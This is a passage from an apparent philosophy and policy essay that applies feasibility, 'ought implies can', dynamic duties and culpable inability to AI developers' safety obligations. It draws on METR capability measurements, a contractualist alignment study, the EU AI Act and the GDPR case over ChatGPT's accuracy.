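Southwood also describes a common mistake in which people judge one thing infeasible because a more demanding version of it is. For example, they conclude that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible when they only have reason to believe that a carbon-neutral economy *without higher petrol prices* is infeasible. Likewise, "we cannot test this model properly" may mean "we cannot test it properly and still release it in March". *The Concept of Feasibility* recommends answering any such claim by asking which facts the speaker is holding fixed. In this example,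 the fixed fact is the release date, which the developer can change.

### What a group can do

No single person can pick all the grapes in a large vineyard before they rot, but a fruit-pickers' union can. Lawford-Smith counts the union as an agent because it has a way of making decisions and coordinating its members. A crowd of strangers does not qualify, even if it has enough people to pick the grapes.

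Brennan and Southwood's formula gives odd results for crowds. Stemplowska imagines everyone on Earth who can touch their nose doing so next Tuesday. If everyone tried, the plan would almost certainly succeed, so it counts as more feasible under the formula than a football team scoring a planned goal. But billions of people have no way to learn that anyone wants them to do this. She therefore requires that each member be in a position to know that their part is needed. Suppose two people in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, must press the same number to save a life. They do not count as able to save it if they cannot communicate, but they could easily do so with a telephone. (The example ignores the chance that both would think of pressing number 1.)

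Even when a group could succeed, it can be unclear what each member owes. Estlund's example is a patient who will die without surgery, which requires one doctor, Slice, to cut and another, Patch, to stitch. Each is going golfing whatever the other does. Cutting without stitching would only make the death more painful, so Slice should not cut if Patch is away, and Patch has nothing to stitch if Slice is away. The patient dies, and it is hard to find anyone who broke a duty.

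Stemplowska answers that if the doctors cannot communicate, and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent, saving the patient is not feasible and neither has failed in a duty to operate. But if Slice has some means of bringing Patch to the operating table, she must not go golfing. This is convincing for doctors who cannot reach each other. If they have telephones but prefer golf, each is surely at fault for not offering to operate if the other will.

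Suppose that five AI developers, who can communicate with one another, would all have to pause training to reduce the danger. Each can stop only its own training. Lawford-Smith treats other people's motivation, but not the agent's own, as a soft constraint on what the agent can achieve. In her example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but hardly feasible for Australia to take them in as immigrants, because Kim will not let them go. By the same reasoning, a developer may be right that it cannot get all five to pause, a kind of difficulty that Anthropic has cited in revising its safety framework. But it cannot claim to be unable to pause its own training. Pausing alone might do no good, but a developer that believes this can still offer to pause if the others do.

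### Measuring what AI can do

The evidence that an AI model "can" do something usually has the form of Brennan and Southwood's formula, a rate of success over a number of attempts. One widely used measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, so it measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI spends on it.

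METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, after first adjusting the model's tools on a separate set of tasks so that it makes a proper attempt. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is a number that sets how steeply performance falls, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is:

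P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, illustrates how much the required success rate matters. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's time horizons for it were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a *k* of about 0.8, from which we can work out the rest of the curve.

| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5, in human working time |
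|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes (METR) |
| 80% | 25 minutes (METR) |
| 90% | about 9 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (calculated) |

The calculated figures are rough. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks get barely harder for AI as the time humans need rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, so a simple curve fits poorly in that range.

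Newer models have gone far beyond GPT-5, and METR's tasks have not kept up. Since May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so exact figures on the 50% scale mean little beyond roughly that point. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in them as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

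A success rate should also be stated with the setting in which it was measured. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents used in the company's own research completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

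Whether OpenAI's agents can do a three-hour research task depends on the test of ability. If success only has to be possible, they can, since they often succeed. If they must succeed at least half the time, they can check training runs but cannot write inference code, and their 46% success rate over all the tasks falls just short. That rate also depends on which tasks the researchers chose to hand over.

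Whether an AI counts as able also depends on the standard for success. METR uses tasks with clear instructions that a computer can score, and has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

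Whether a success rate is good enough depends partly on whether anyone can try again. *The Concept of Feasibility* describes a snooker player who makes a difficult shot one time in eight. Making the shot is not feasible for this player in one attempt, but it is feasible within about eight, which give a roughly 66% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help an AI model less than this example suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so even unlimited attempts would have raised its success rate only from about half to about two-thirds. A developer benefits from the extra attempts only if it can tell which one worked.

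When assigning duties, the success rate that counts as being able depends on whether the ability is useful or dangerous. A hospital that wants an AI model to check prescriptions needs it to be right almost every time, so a model that catches 46% of errors is not able to do the job alone. An attacker who wants a model to break into a computer network may need only one success. If the model has a 5% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give the attacker a 92% chance of getting in. A developer that required a 50% success rate per attempt for both abilities would wrongly conclude that its model is unable to break in.

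## Ideal theory, nonideal theory and duties to become able

Ideally, an AI model would refuse every dangerous request and answer every harmless one, but every current model gets some of these decisions wrong. A regulator could still make this standard a binding rule, adopt it as a long-term target, or require developers to do the research that might make it achievable. Which option makes sense depends partly on an older dispute in political philosophy about how useful an ideal is to people who cannot reach it.

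The dispute goes back to John Rawls, who described his two principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as an "ideal theory". The first requires extensive and equal civil and political liberties, and the second requires economic arrangements that do as much as possible for the worst-off, given fair equality of opportunity. In *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, Berg (2015) explains that Rawls also saw the need for a nonideal theory of what to do in the world as it is, but did not develop one in *A Theory of Justice*. Philosophers paid little attention to the distinction until the 2000s, and since then they have used it for several different things.

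Some writers use "ideal theory" for theory that assumes everyone complies with the rules, and "nonideal theory" for theory that allows for people who don't. Others distinguish the two by how many facts a theory takes into account, such as human selfishness or a shortage of money. The terms can also distinguish an account of the final goal from an account of how to get there. A theory can be ideal in one of these ways and not in another. For example, a rule on filters that works only if every developer obeys it assumes full compliance, even if it requires only existing technology.

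Berg therefore settles for a broad definition, in which ideal theory describes the best version of something and nonideal theory covers what to do when we fall short of it. Some nonideal duties have nothing to do with getting closer to the ideal. For instance, a developer may owe compensation to someone its model has harmed, even though paying it does not improve the model.

### Whether a principle can be true if nobody can follow it

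G. A. Cohen held that justice can require things that are infeasible. According to Gilabert's *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), Cohen distinguished fundamental principles of justice, which do not depend on facts, from "rules of regulation", which people adopt after considering the facts and their other values. On this view, if nobody can follow a principle, that may be a reason to adopt a different rule, but it is no reason to stop believing the principle.

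David Estlund makes a related argument about motivation. Even if human nature includes a large dose of selfishness, he claims, that does not refute a theory that requires people to be less selfish (quoted in Lawford-Smith 2010, *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*). One of his examples is people who cannot bring themselves to stop littering when it takes extra effort, though we still think they ought to stop. Gilabert replies that the litterers seem unwilling rather than unable, and that Estlund himself allows that the requirement may lapse in clearer cases of inability, such as phobias.

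This reply does little to weaken Cohen's point, because a fundamental principle need not tell anyone what to do today. Lawford-Smith distinguishes two versions of the complaint that a theory is infeasible. On the strong version, every political theory must respect certain facts, so none can sensibly demand, for instance, that everyone earn more than the average income. The weak version applies only to theories that require action. Someone who demands that all countries disarm immediately has to show that they can, but someone who says only that a disarmed world would be better does not.

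Gilabert similarly separates evaluative judgements, which compare outcomes as if we could bring about any of them, from prescriptive judgements, which say what to do given what we can achieve. For example, one economy has little regulation, a second adds good schools for poorer children, and a third also supplements the wages of less talented workers. Someone who thinks it unfair to be worse off through no fault of one's own will rank the third highest and the first lowest. If the third cannot be achieved, the ranking still gives people a reason to choose the second over the first and to look for ways to make the third possible.

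Similarly, a regulator could use the standard for AI models to rank existing models by how often they err, even if none meets it. To make the standard a rule that developers break if their models fall short, the regulator would also have to show that developers can comply. Berg draws this distinction within "ought implies can" itself, using a thin version of the principle for ideal morality, which makes no allowance for human flaws, and a thicker version for guiding action.

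### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

The economist Amartya Sen doubts that a picture of the perfect society helps us choose between imperfect ones, because the one that most resembles it may not be the best of them. In Sen's example, as Gilabert reports it, someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

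Gaus (2018) states this worry more formally. In his example, a society has to organise four areas (public goods, private goods, incomes and employment) and can run each through a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. That allows 3⁴ = 81 possible societies, and ten areas would allow 59,049. A theory of justice includes a score for each society and an account of which societies resemble one another. Gaus imagines a socialist with the following view, in which each row is more like the ideal than the one above it.

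| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Employment | Justice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the ideal | bureaucracy | market | bureaucracy | market | 60 |
| Present society | bureaucracy | market | market | market | 50 |
| One step closer | vote | market | market | market | 40 |
| Two steps closer | vote | market | bureaucracy | market | unknown |
| Ideal | vote | market | vote | vote | 100 |

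The step closer to the ideal makes things worse because the parts interact. As long as the market sets incomes, the rich can use their wealth to influence votes, so putting public goods to a vote may give them more control than they had under the bureaucracy. Letting officials set incomes would make the distribution fairer but move the society away from self-government. The socialist therefore faces what Gaus calls "The Choice" between improving society now and making it more like the ideal.

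Whether it is worth accepting a score of 40 depends on what happens next. Suppose that this step leads to the ideal with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the society stuck at 40. The expected score is:

100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 60*p*

This exceeds the 60 available in the other direction only if *p* is greater than one-third. But Gaus argues that nobody can estimate such a probability reliably. We can predict roughly how a slightly altered society would work, but not how one that differs from ours in many ways at once would. The ideal's score of 100 is also uncertain, and Gaus expects people to revise it drastically as they get nearer to the ideal.

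Gaus adapts the model from evolutionary biology, where *N* is the number of parts and *K* is the number of other parts that affect each one. If *K* is zero, people can improve each part separately and the total will rise. As *N* and *K* increase, the effects of small changes become less predictable, and The Choice becomes almost certain to arise somewhere.

Gaus admits that a different theorist might count bureaucratic control of incomes as a step towards the ideal, which would remove the socialist's dilemma. *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, a reply to Gaus, argues that Rawls's followers do not face The Choice, because dealing with local injustices can naturally lead citizens to develop conceptions of full justice. Gilabert replies to Sen that we can use the principles behind an ideal to judge which resemblances matter, just as taste may matter more than colour in wine. This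 answers the wine example but helps less against Gaus, since we can know what makes a society just without knowing how an unfamiliar one would work.

AI developers can face a version of The Choice. The ideal model would judge every request on its merits and need no blanket bans on topics. A developer that lifts its ban on questions about toxins makes its model more like the ideal one, but if the model's judgement is still poor, it will give out more dangerous information than before. A regulator that aims for the ideal should therefore measure how much harm models do, not how closely their design resembles it.

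However, developers who attempt only small improvements can reach a dead end. Gaus describes a manufacturer that puts most of its research teams on slightly modifying an existing product and a few on radical ideas whose prospects nobody can calculate. The same division would make sense for safety research.

### Gilabert's dynamic duties

Gilabert argues that an ambitious principle can create duties now even if nobody can yet satisfy it. A dynamic duty is a duty to change one's circumstances so that a goal becomes achievable, or at least more achievable. The reasoning goes like this:

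1. *Keep the principle.* The failure of one way of implementing it does not refute it. Socialists who see that central planning was inefficient and oppressive can look for other ways to pursue equality, such as market socialism. Similarly, a developer whose keyword filter fails can try another method.
2. *Find out what blocks it.* If the obstacle is a hard constraint, there is no duty to achieve the goal. If it is a soft one, such as a lack of political support, people may be able to overcome it.
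3. *Act now to remove the obstacle.* This requires what Gilabert calls dynamic power, the ability to change one's present circumstances so that one becomes better able to bring about the outcome. Workers who could not yet win limits on working hours could campaign for the vote, and later use it to win them.

Dynamic duties apply immediately. A developer that cannot yet build an error-free model can still hire researchers, pay for experiments and give outside testers access. If it does none of this, it is already failing in its duty. A company could publish a safety goal without committing itself to any of these steps.

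Dynamic duties can also require someone to pass over the best option available today. In Gilabert's example, a party leader, Celeste, could join an alliance that would win the next election and carry out some reforms. But a less progressive party would dominate the alliance and put deeper reforms out of reach for the foreseeable future. If she waits for the following election, her own party will probably lead the alliance and be able to do much more.

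A developer in a similar position might have a model that gives 100 harmful answers a month. If the developer spends this year's budget on patching known weaknesses, the number will fall to 60 and stay there. If it spends the budget on finding out why the model gives such answers, the number will be 90 for the first year, and then 10 if the research succeeds or 90 if it fails. Over three years, patching leads to 2,160 harmful answers, successful research to 1,320, and failed research to 3,240. The research is therefore the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 56%.

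Gilabert warns that the intermediate stage of such plans may become permanent, may violate some people's rights for the benefit of others, or could even lead to catastrophe. He suggests that if the stakes are extremely high and nobody can assign probabilities, it may be appropriate to choose the path whose worst outcome is least bad. This matters for developers who argue that they must build more powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Their argument has the same form as Celeste's, but the intermediate stage is itself dangerous.

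### Whether dynamic feasibility is a separate idea

David Wiens objects that if we can make an outcome feasible by taking certain steps, then it is already feasible, though by a complicated route. In *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, Southwood and Wiens state the principle behind this objection, which is that if an agent can act at one time to make an outcome feasible for itself at a later time, then achieving the outcome at that later time is already feasible at the earlier time. They do not insist on the principle, but if it is true, dynamic feasibility may be redundant.

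The principle fits the earlier case of the developer that can improve its filter by the deadline if it starts in time. Starting work is part of meeting the limit, so the developer doesn't need a separate duty to become able.

Gilabert considers the disagreement merely terminological. We can say that people who learn a language gain a new ability, or that they were always able to speak it eventually, by learning it first. Either way, they have to start learning. This seems right when the steps are likely to work. But nobody knows in advance whether a research project will succeed, so a developer may have a duty to do the research without having a duty to reach the goal. In such cases, the duty to become able is not redundant.

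Southwood and Wiens define dynamic duties more strictly than this, as having two parts. Someone whose salary is too low to give Oxfam $1,000 a month might have a dynamic duty to find a better-paid job and then to give the money. A regulator should spell out both parts, because a developer could pay for research into a safeguard and then never install it.

Silva answers Wiens with the example of same-sex marriage in the United States, where support rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones. Silva argues that legalisation became highly feasible over time, and was not already highly feasible in the 1980s by some long route. The example shows that feasibility can change, but it gives less support for a duty, because campaigners cannot make one generation replace another. Likewise, a safeguard may become affordable because chips get cheaper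 or a competitor publishes a method, but a developer that merely waits for this is not fulfilling a dynamic duty.

Wiens and David Miller also doubt that anyone can see far enough ahead to judge what will become feasible. Silva accepts this for projects that would take 500 years, but not for ones that would take decades. Legislators can pass a law that takes effect many years later, which weakens opposition without requiring them to foresee everything in between. The French government did something similar in 2017, when it decided to ban sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040.

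Gilabert adds that ignorance is itself an obstacle that people may have a duty to overcome. This is probably the most useful part of the account for AI, because a developer may not know whether a safeguard is possible but can usually find out more.

### Duties that seem binding although hopeless

Dynamic duties require some route to the goal, and Southwood and Wiens consider a case in which there is none. A repressive state is going to stone a woman to death for adultery in 12 hours, and we know nothing can save her. Under even a very weak version of "ought implies can", we have no duty to achieve something when we know we are certain to fail, yet it may seem that we have a duty not to give up on her.

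Southwood and Wiens reject four ways of resolving this puzzle:

- *A duty to try.* Trying to save her involves intending to give ourselves some chance of success, which is irrational if we know that we have none.
- *A duty to get as close as possible.* Nothing we can do comes close to saving her. In any case, people who settle for the next best thing may have given up on the original goal.
- *A duty to do one's part.* This usually depends on whether others will do theirs, whereas the duty not to give up on her does not.
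- *A dynamic duty.* Nothing we can do within the 12 hours would make the rescue possible.

Southwood and Wiens's own solution is a duty to *devote* ourselves to saving her. This means valuing the outcome and, because of its value, doing things that would help to achieve it in more favourable conditions, such as protesting and lobbying governments. We can do this even though she will die, so the duty is consistent with "ought implies can". They argue that we owe her more than a public show of respect, such as a vigil, because only actions directed at her release fully honour her status as a person.

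They restrict these duties to values that call for honouring rather than promotion. Suppose that ending factory farming were hopeless. Our reasons to prevent animal suffering would then support reducing it as much as we could, but would not require us to devote ourselves to the hopeless goal. Even where there is a duty of devotion, other reasons can outweigh it. If insisting on the complete eradication of racial discrimination made it harder to reduce, we should aim to reduce it instead.

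Part of the standard for AI models may be hopeless too. If a toxicologist and a poisoner type the same question, and the model knows nothing else about them, it cannot reliably answer one and refuse the other. The main reason to refuse the poisoner is to prevent harm, which is a value to promote. So on Southwood and Wiens's account, the developer has no duty to devote itself to a perfect record, but it has reason to reduce the harm.

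The developer may also be able to change the situation. The toxin problem is insoluble only if we treat it as fixed that the model receives nothing but the question. If the developer can check who its users are, much of the difficulty disappears. This supports Guillery's claim, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, that theories that hold few facts fixed can help with immediate decisions.

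### Ideal and nonideal theory in AI research

Computer scientists took up this debate in work on fairness. In 2020, Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argued that much research on fair machine learning was a simple form of ideal theory. Researchers chose a statistical pattern they expected in a fair world, measured how far an algorithm departed from it, and adjusted the algorithm to close the gap. Fazelpour and Lipton objected that researchers who did this ignored how the gap had arisen, who was responsible for it and how the adjustment would affect people.

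Suppose a bank approves loans for 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another. It could equalise the rates by turning down more people in the first group until its rate is also 40%. The figures would then look more like those of a fair world, but nobody in the second group would be better off.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, instead build an AI system's limits into the standard itself. They start from contractualism, the view that the right decision is one the affected people would agree to in a fair negotiation. In the ideal negotiation, everyone is rational and has perfect information and unlimited time. No AI system can work out the result of such a negotiation for every decision, so Levine and colleagues propose less demanding approximations for it to aim at. The system could ask real people to negotiate,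 simulate their negotiation, consider what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or follow an established rule.

It should choose the method with the greatest expected benefit after costs:

max over *m* of E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

Here *m* is the method, xₘ is the arrangement it leads to, Δuᵢ is how much person *i* gains compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. Because the formula multiplies the gains, an arrangement that leaves one person with no gain has a benefit of zero.

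Suppose that following a rule has an expected benefit of 10 and a cost of 1, while simulating a negotiation has a benefit of 14 and a cost of 6. The system should follow the rule, because its net benefit is 9 and the simulation's is 8. If cheaper computing reduces the cost of the simulation to 3, the simulation's net benefit rises to 11, and the system should simulate the negotiation instead. The fall in cost changes what the system ought to do without changing the standard.

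Levine and colleagues tested part of this idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when the agent cannot contact the collaborator. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protected.

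When Levine and colleagues told the models to follow rules, the models did well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. With simulated negotiation they were almost perfect on both, but they produced the most text, which was the study's measure of resource use. Models that first chose between the two methods, based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, fell in between. They mostly used rules for the easy cases and negotiated more often for the hard ones. The smallest model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, gained most from this approach.

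The experiment shows that models can trade effort for accuracy, but it is weak evidence that contractualism is the right standard. Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they used the answer that a simulated negotiation would give, so it is unsurprising that simulating a negotiation scored well.

Someone must also decide how much weight the formula gives to computing costs relative to people's interests. A developer that weighted those costs heavily could make a hasty answer count as the right one. Although the framework allows for changing costs, it does not require anyone to reduce them. A system that does the best it can at current costs meets the standard, however little its developer has spent on improving it. Gilabert's account would add a duty for the developer to make the better methods affordable.

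## Inability that the developer caused, and the option not to release

A developer that neglects safety research may later be unable to build a safeguard. Philosophers call this *culpable inability*, because the agent is to blame for being unable, and they disagree about whether the agent still has the duty.

In *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, Bassford describes a case in which Savanna promises at 1 pm to meet Emma for dinner at 6. At 3:30 she goes to see a film that ends at 5:30, and the restaurant is an hour's drive from the cinema. By the time she leaves, she cannot keep her promise.

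### Whether the duty survives

Critics of "ought implies can" hold that Savanna still has a duty to be at the restaurant at 6, so the principle is false. On their view, her inability might excuse her, but it does not cancel the duty. This easily explains why she should apologise, since she is about to break a duty she still has. But it also means that at 5:30 she has a duty she cannot use to decide what to do.

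Bassford agrees that the duty persists but keeps a weaker version of the principle. If 0 is the time when the duty began, then:

Oₜ(Xᵤ) → Cₜ(Xᵤ) or C₀(Xᵤ)

On Bassford's view, an agent has a duty only if it can fulfil the duty now or could have done so when the duty began. Savanna could have kept her promise when she made it, so she still has the duty at 5:30. Likewise, a debtor who is robbed on the way to the bank still has a duty to pay. The debtor is not to blame, but Bassford treats blame as a separate question.

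On Vranas's view, Savanna's duty ended at about 5 pm, when it became too late to set off, and her fault was staying in the cinema. Bassford objects that an all-things-considered duty normally ends because a more important duty overrides it or the other person waives it, and neither happened here. A defender of Vranas can reply that inability also ends a duty, but that is the point in dispute.

Bassford's version has more trouble with people who were never able to comply. Margo orders a $5 coffee, having deliberately left her wallet at home. She cannot pay when the bill arrives, and she was never able to pay while she owed the money. Bassford concludes that she never had an all-things-considered duty to pay, only a weaker kind of duty, though he adds that breaking it can still be a serious wrong. This is awkward, because Margo planned to cheat and Savanna was merely careless. Tracing the blame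 back works better for Margo, since ordering the coffee was already wrong. A company that publishes a safety commitment after dismissing the only people who could carry it out is in Margo's position.

Vranas traces the blame back to the earlier decision and also replaces the old duty with a new one. Savanna's new duty is to call Emma and apologise. A duty of repair alone, however, can make inability profitable. If a filter would cost $10 million to build and compensating the victims would cost $2 million, a developer saves $8 million by making itself unable to build the filter. A regulator would therefore have to penalise the earlier decision as well.

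For a regulator, these answers differ mainly in what it must prove. If the duty persists, the regulator only has to show that the filter missed the limit on the due date. If blame traces back to the decision that made compliance impossible, the regulator has to find that decision and show that the developer could have foreseen the result. The evidence will mostly be in the developer's files, so a regulator that relies on tracing should require developers to keep records of such decisions.

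### Experiments on "ought" and ability

Defenders of "ought implies can" often present it as common sense. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, tested this in eight experiments with American participants recruited online, about 40 for each version of a story. In the first experiment, Walter has promised to pick up Brown from the airport, but a car accident leaves him physically unable to go. Participants chose one of four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able", and 80% chose "obligated" but "not able".

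In their last experiment, Buckwalter and Turri asked some of the 79 participants about Walter's obligation and others about blame. In the obligation group, 85% again said that he was obligated but unable. In the blame group, 97% said that he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that ordinary morality may follow the principle "blame implies can" rather than "ought implies can".

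Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that participants were only summarising the story, in which Walter first has an obligation and then loses the ability to meet it. They repeated the airport experiment with three wordings. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When the options said that Walter was obligated "even if" he was unable, or not obligated "because" he was unable, 5% said he was obligated and 88% said he was not. The third wording only changed the order, putting the inability first in each sentence, and it split participants almost evenly.

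In a follow-up, they asked 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident. Twenty-three said no. Kurthy and colleagues then reran four of the original stories with clearer questions and small changes to the text.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: has the duty but is unable | Kurthy and colleagues: no longer has the duty |
|---|---|---|
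| Walter cannot drive to the airport after an accident | 80% | 99% |
| A paralysed playground worker cannot remove broken glass | 88% ("duty") or 98% ("ought") | 86% |
| A lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers | 93% | 79% |
| A man who becomes paralysed cannot save a drowning girl | 88% | 73% |

In one version of the playground story, Kurthy and colleagues left out the words "because he is unable", which might have pushed people towards the second answer. The result hardly changed, at 84% instead of 88%.

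Their explanation is convincing for Walter, but it doesn't cover another version of Buckwalter and Turri's drowning story, in which the man had been paralysed since birth. In that version, 95% of participants said that he ought to save the girl but could not. They cannot have meant that he had the duty until he lost the ability, because he never had the ability. Kurthy and colleagues reran only the version with sudden paralysis. Some participants may have used "ought" in its ideal sense, meaning that a rescue would be the best outcome.

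In all these stories the inability is bad luck. *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2016) compared bad luck with inability that a person causes on purpose. In one story, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. He decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Sixty percent gave a rating above zero. In a similar story where the car broke down unexpectedly, most did not give a rating above zero. In a later experiment with a different story of deliberate inability, 50% did.

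So people are more willing to say that someone still has a duty when that person is to blame for being unable to fulfil it. Chituc and colleagues also argued that blame, rather than ability, explains these judgements. In their second experiment, which used only a story about a breakdown, they looked at participants who agreed that the character could not keep his promise. Among them, ratings of "ought" correlated weakly with blame (0.24) and not detectably with ability (0.07). Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment in the same way and found that "ought" correlated with both blame (0.40) and ability (0.32).

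Neither set of correlations settles whether blame influences people's answers. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those answers, and one of 0.40 for 16%. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who thinks that Adams still ought to go may blame him for that reason. The contrast between the two kinds of story is better evidence that blame matters, because the experimenters themselves changed the cause of the inability. But Kurthy and colleagues point out that Adams behaves rather strangely for a friend, which may have led some participants to misread the question.

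These findings fit Bradley's exception for people who are to blame for their own inability. They also suggest that a developer's claim that it was unable to meet a duty will persuade fewer people if the developer caused the inability, though the findings concern a broken lunch date, which is very different from a defective AI model.

### Not releasing the system

There is a more direct reply to a developer that pleads impossibility, which does not depend on who caused it. Let S be some safety standard, and compare two duties:

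- Make the released system meet S.
- Do not release the system unless it meets S.

If nobody knows how to make the system meet S, the developer cannot fulfil the first duty. It can still fulfil the second by not releasing the system, because that duty is conditional and the developer controls the condition. If it releases anyway, it cannot defend itself by saying that S was impossible, since nothing forced it to release.

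European law already contains duties of this form. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, quote a rule for importers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An importer with sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act must not put it on the market until it complies. The importer may be unable to fix another company's software, but it can always decline to sell it.

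A developer might answer that it has no real choice because releasing models is its whole business. That is a claim about the harm of not releasing, not about whether the developer is able to hold a model back. The developer would therefore have to show how much it would lose, who else would suffer, and whether delaying the release would be enough, without cancelling it. The argument that competitors will release anyway also doesn't show that the developer is unable to hold back.

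The reply has a serious limitation, because it works for any standard. Manufacturers could obey a rule that cars must never crash by selling no cars. Developers could just as easily obey a duty not to release a model until it never makes a mistake, and this would keep every current model off the market. The option not to release therefore shows that a developer can comply, but it gives no reason to think the standard is sensible. Anyone who proposes S still has to show that having no system is better than having one that falls short of it.

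Withholding a model that fails a safety standard is sometimes worse than releasing it. Suppose that hospital staff miss 5 in every 100 dangerous drug combinations, and a new model would miss 2, but the standard allows only 1 in 1,000. If hospitals would use the model in place of their existing checks, withholding it leads to three more missed combinations in every 100. The developer can obey the rule by not releasing the model, but patients would be worse off. The regulator should then set a limit that the model can meet, perhaps for a fixed period, or let hospitals use the model alongside their own checks.

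Withholding the model can also break another duty. If the developer has signed a contract to supply the hospital in January, and may not supply a model that falls short of S, it cannot fulfil both duties unless it can reach S by then. It could have avoided the conflict by making the contract depend on the model passing the tests. Since it didn't, the sensible course is usually to withhold the model and compensate the hospital. The duty to compensate is a duty of repair, like Savanna's.

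### Negligence and people who fall short of the standard

Courts have long held people liable for failing to meet standards that may have been beyond them. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man of below-average intelligence put a hayrick at the edge of his land. It caught fire spontaneously, and his neighbour's house burned down. He argued that he should not be liable for lacking the highest intelligence, but the court held him to "a regard to caution such as a man of ordinary prudence would observe".

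According to *Legal Obligation and Ability*, the philosopher Wilmot-Smith argued in 2023 that a legal system is better for containing some duties that people cannot fulfil, because courts and insurers can apply a common standard more easily than a personal one. It is hard to find out what a particular person could do at a given moment. The paper replies that a common standard gives no guidance to someone who cannot meet it. It proposes that courts instead presume the defendant had normal abilities but allow him to prove otherwise.

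That presumption would be appropriate for AI developers. A court could assume that a developer was able to do what competent developers do, and leave it to the developer, which has the records, to show otherwise. The objection about guidance is also weaker for a company than for a person of limited intelligence, because a company can hire people who understand the risk.

*Legal Obligation and Ability* adds in a footnote that nobody doubted Menlove was physically able to move the hay. The dispute was about whether the danger should have occurred to him. The case is therefore weaker support for impossible duties than it seems. Menlove could have complied by stacking the hay somewhere else, even if he knew nothing about how hay ignites. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know how to test a model for some danger can choose not to release it, provided the developer realises how little it knows.

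### ChatGPT's false statements

The claim that a developer cannot comply has been argued most fully in Europe, over false statements that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT makes about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate, and gives people rights to have errors corrected or data erased. These rules are difficult to apply to a language model because it produces its answers from patterns learned in training, so there may be no single entry to correct, as there would be in a database. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes official findings that OpenAI suggested people ask for erasure instead where the complexity of ChatGPT made correction infeasible.

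Those findings come from a taskforce set up in 2023 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities. The taskforce published its report on 24 May 2024. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* explains that the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processed data to train the model, not to provide accurate information. But people may take ChatGPT's answers as fact, so the taskforce said that OpenAI must warn them that the text may be biased or made up. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that such measures are useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

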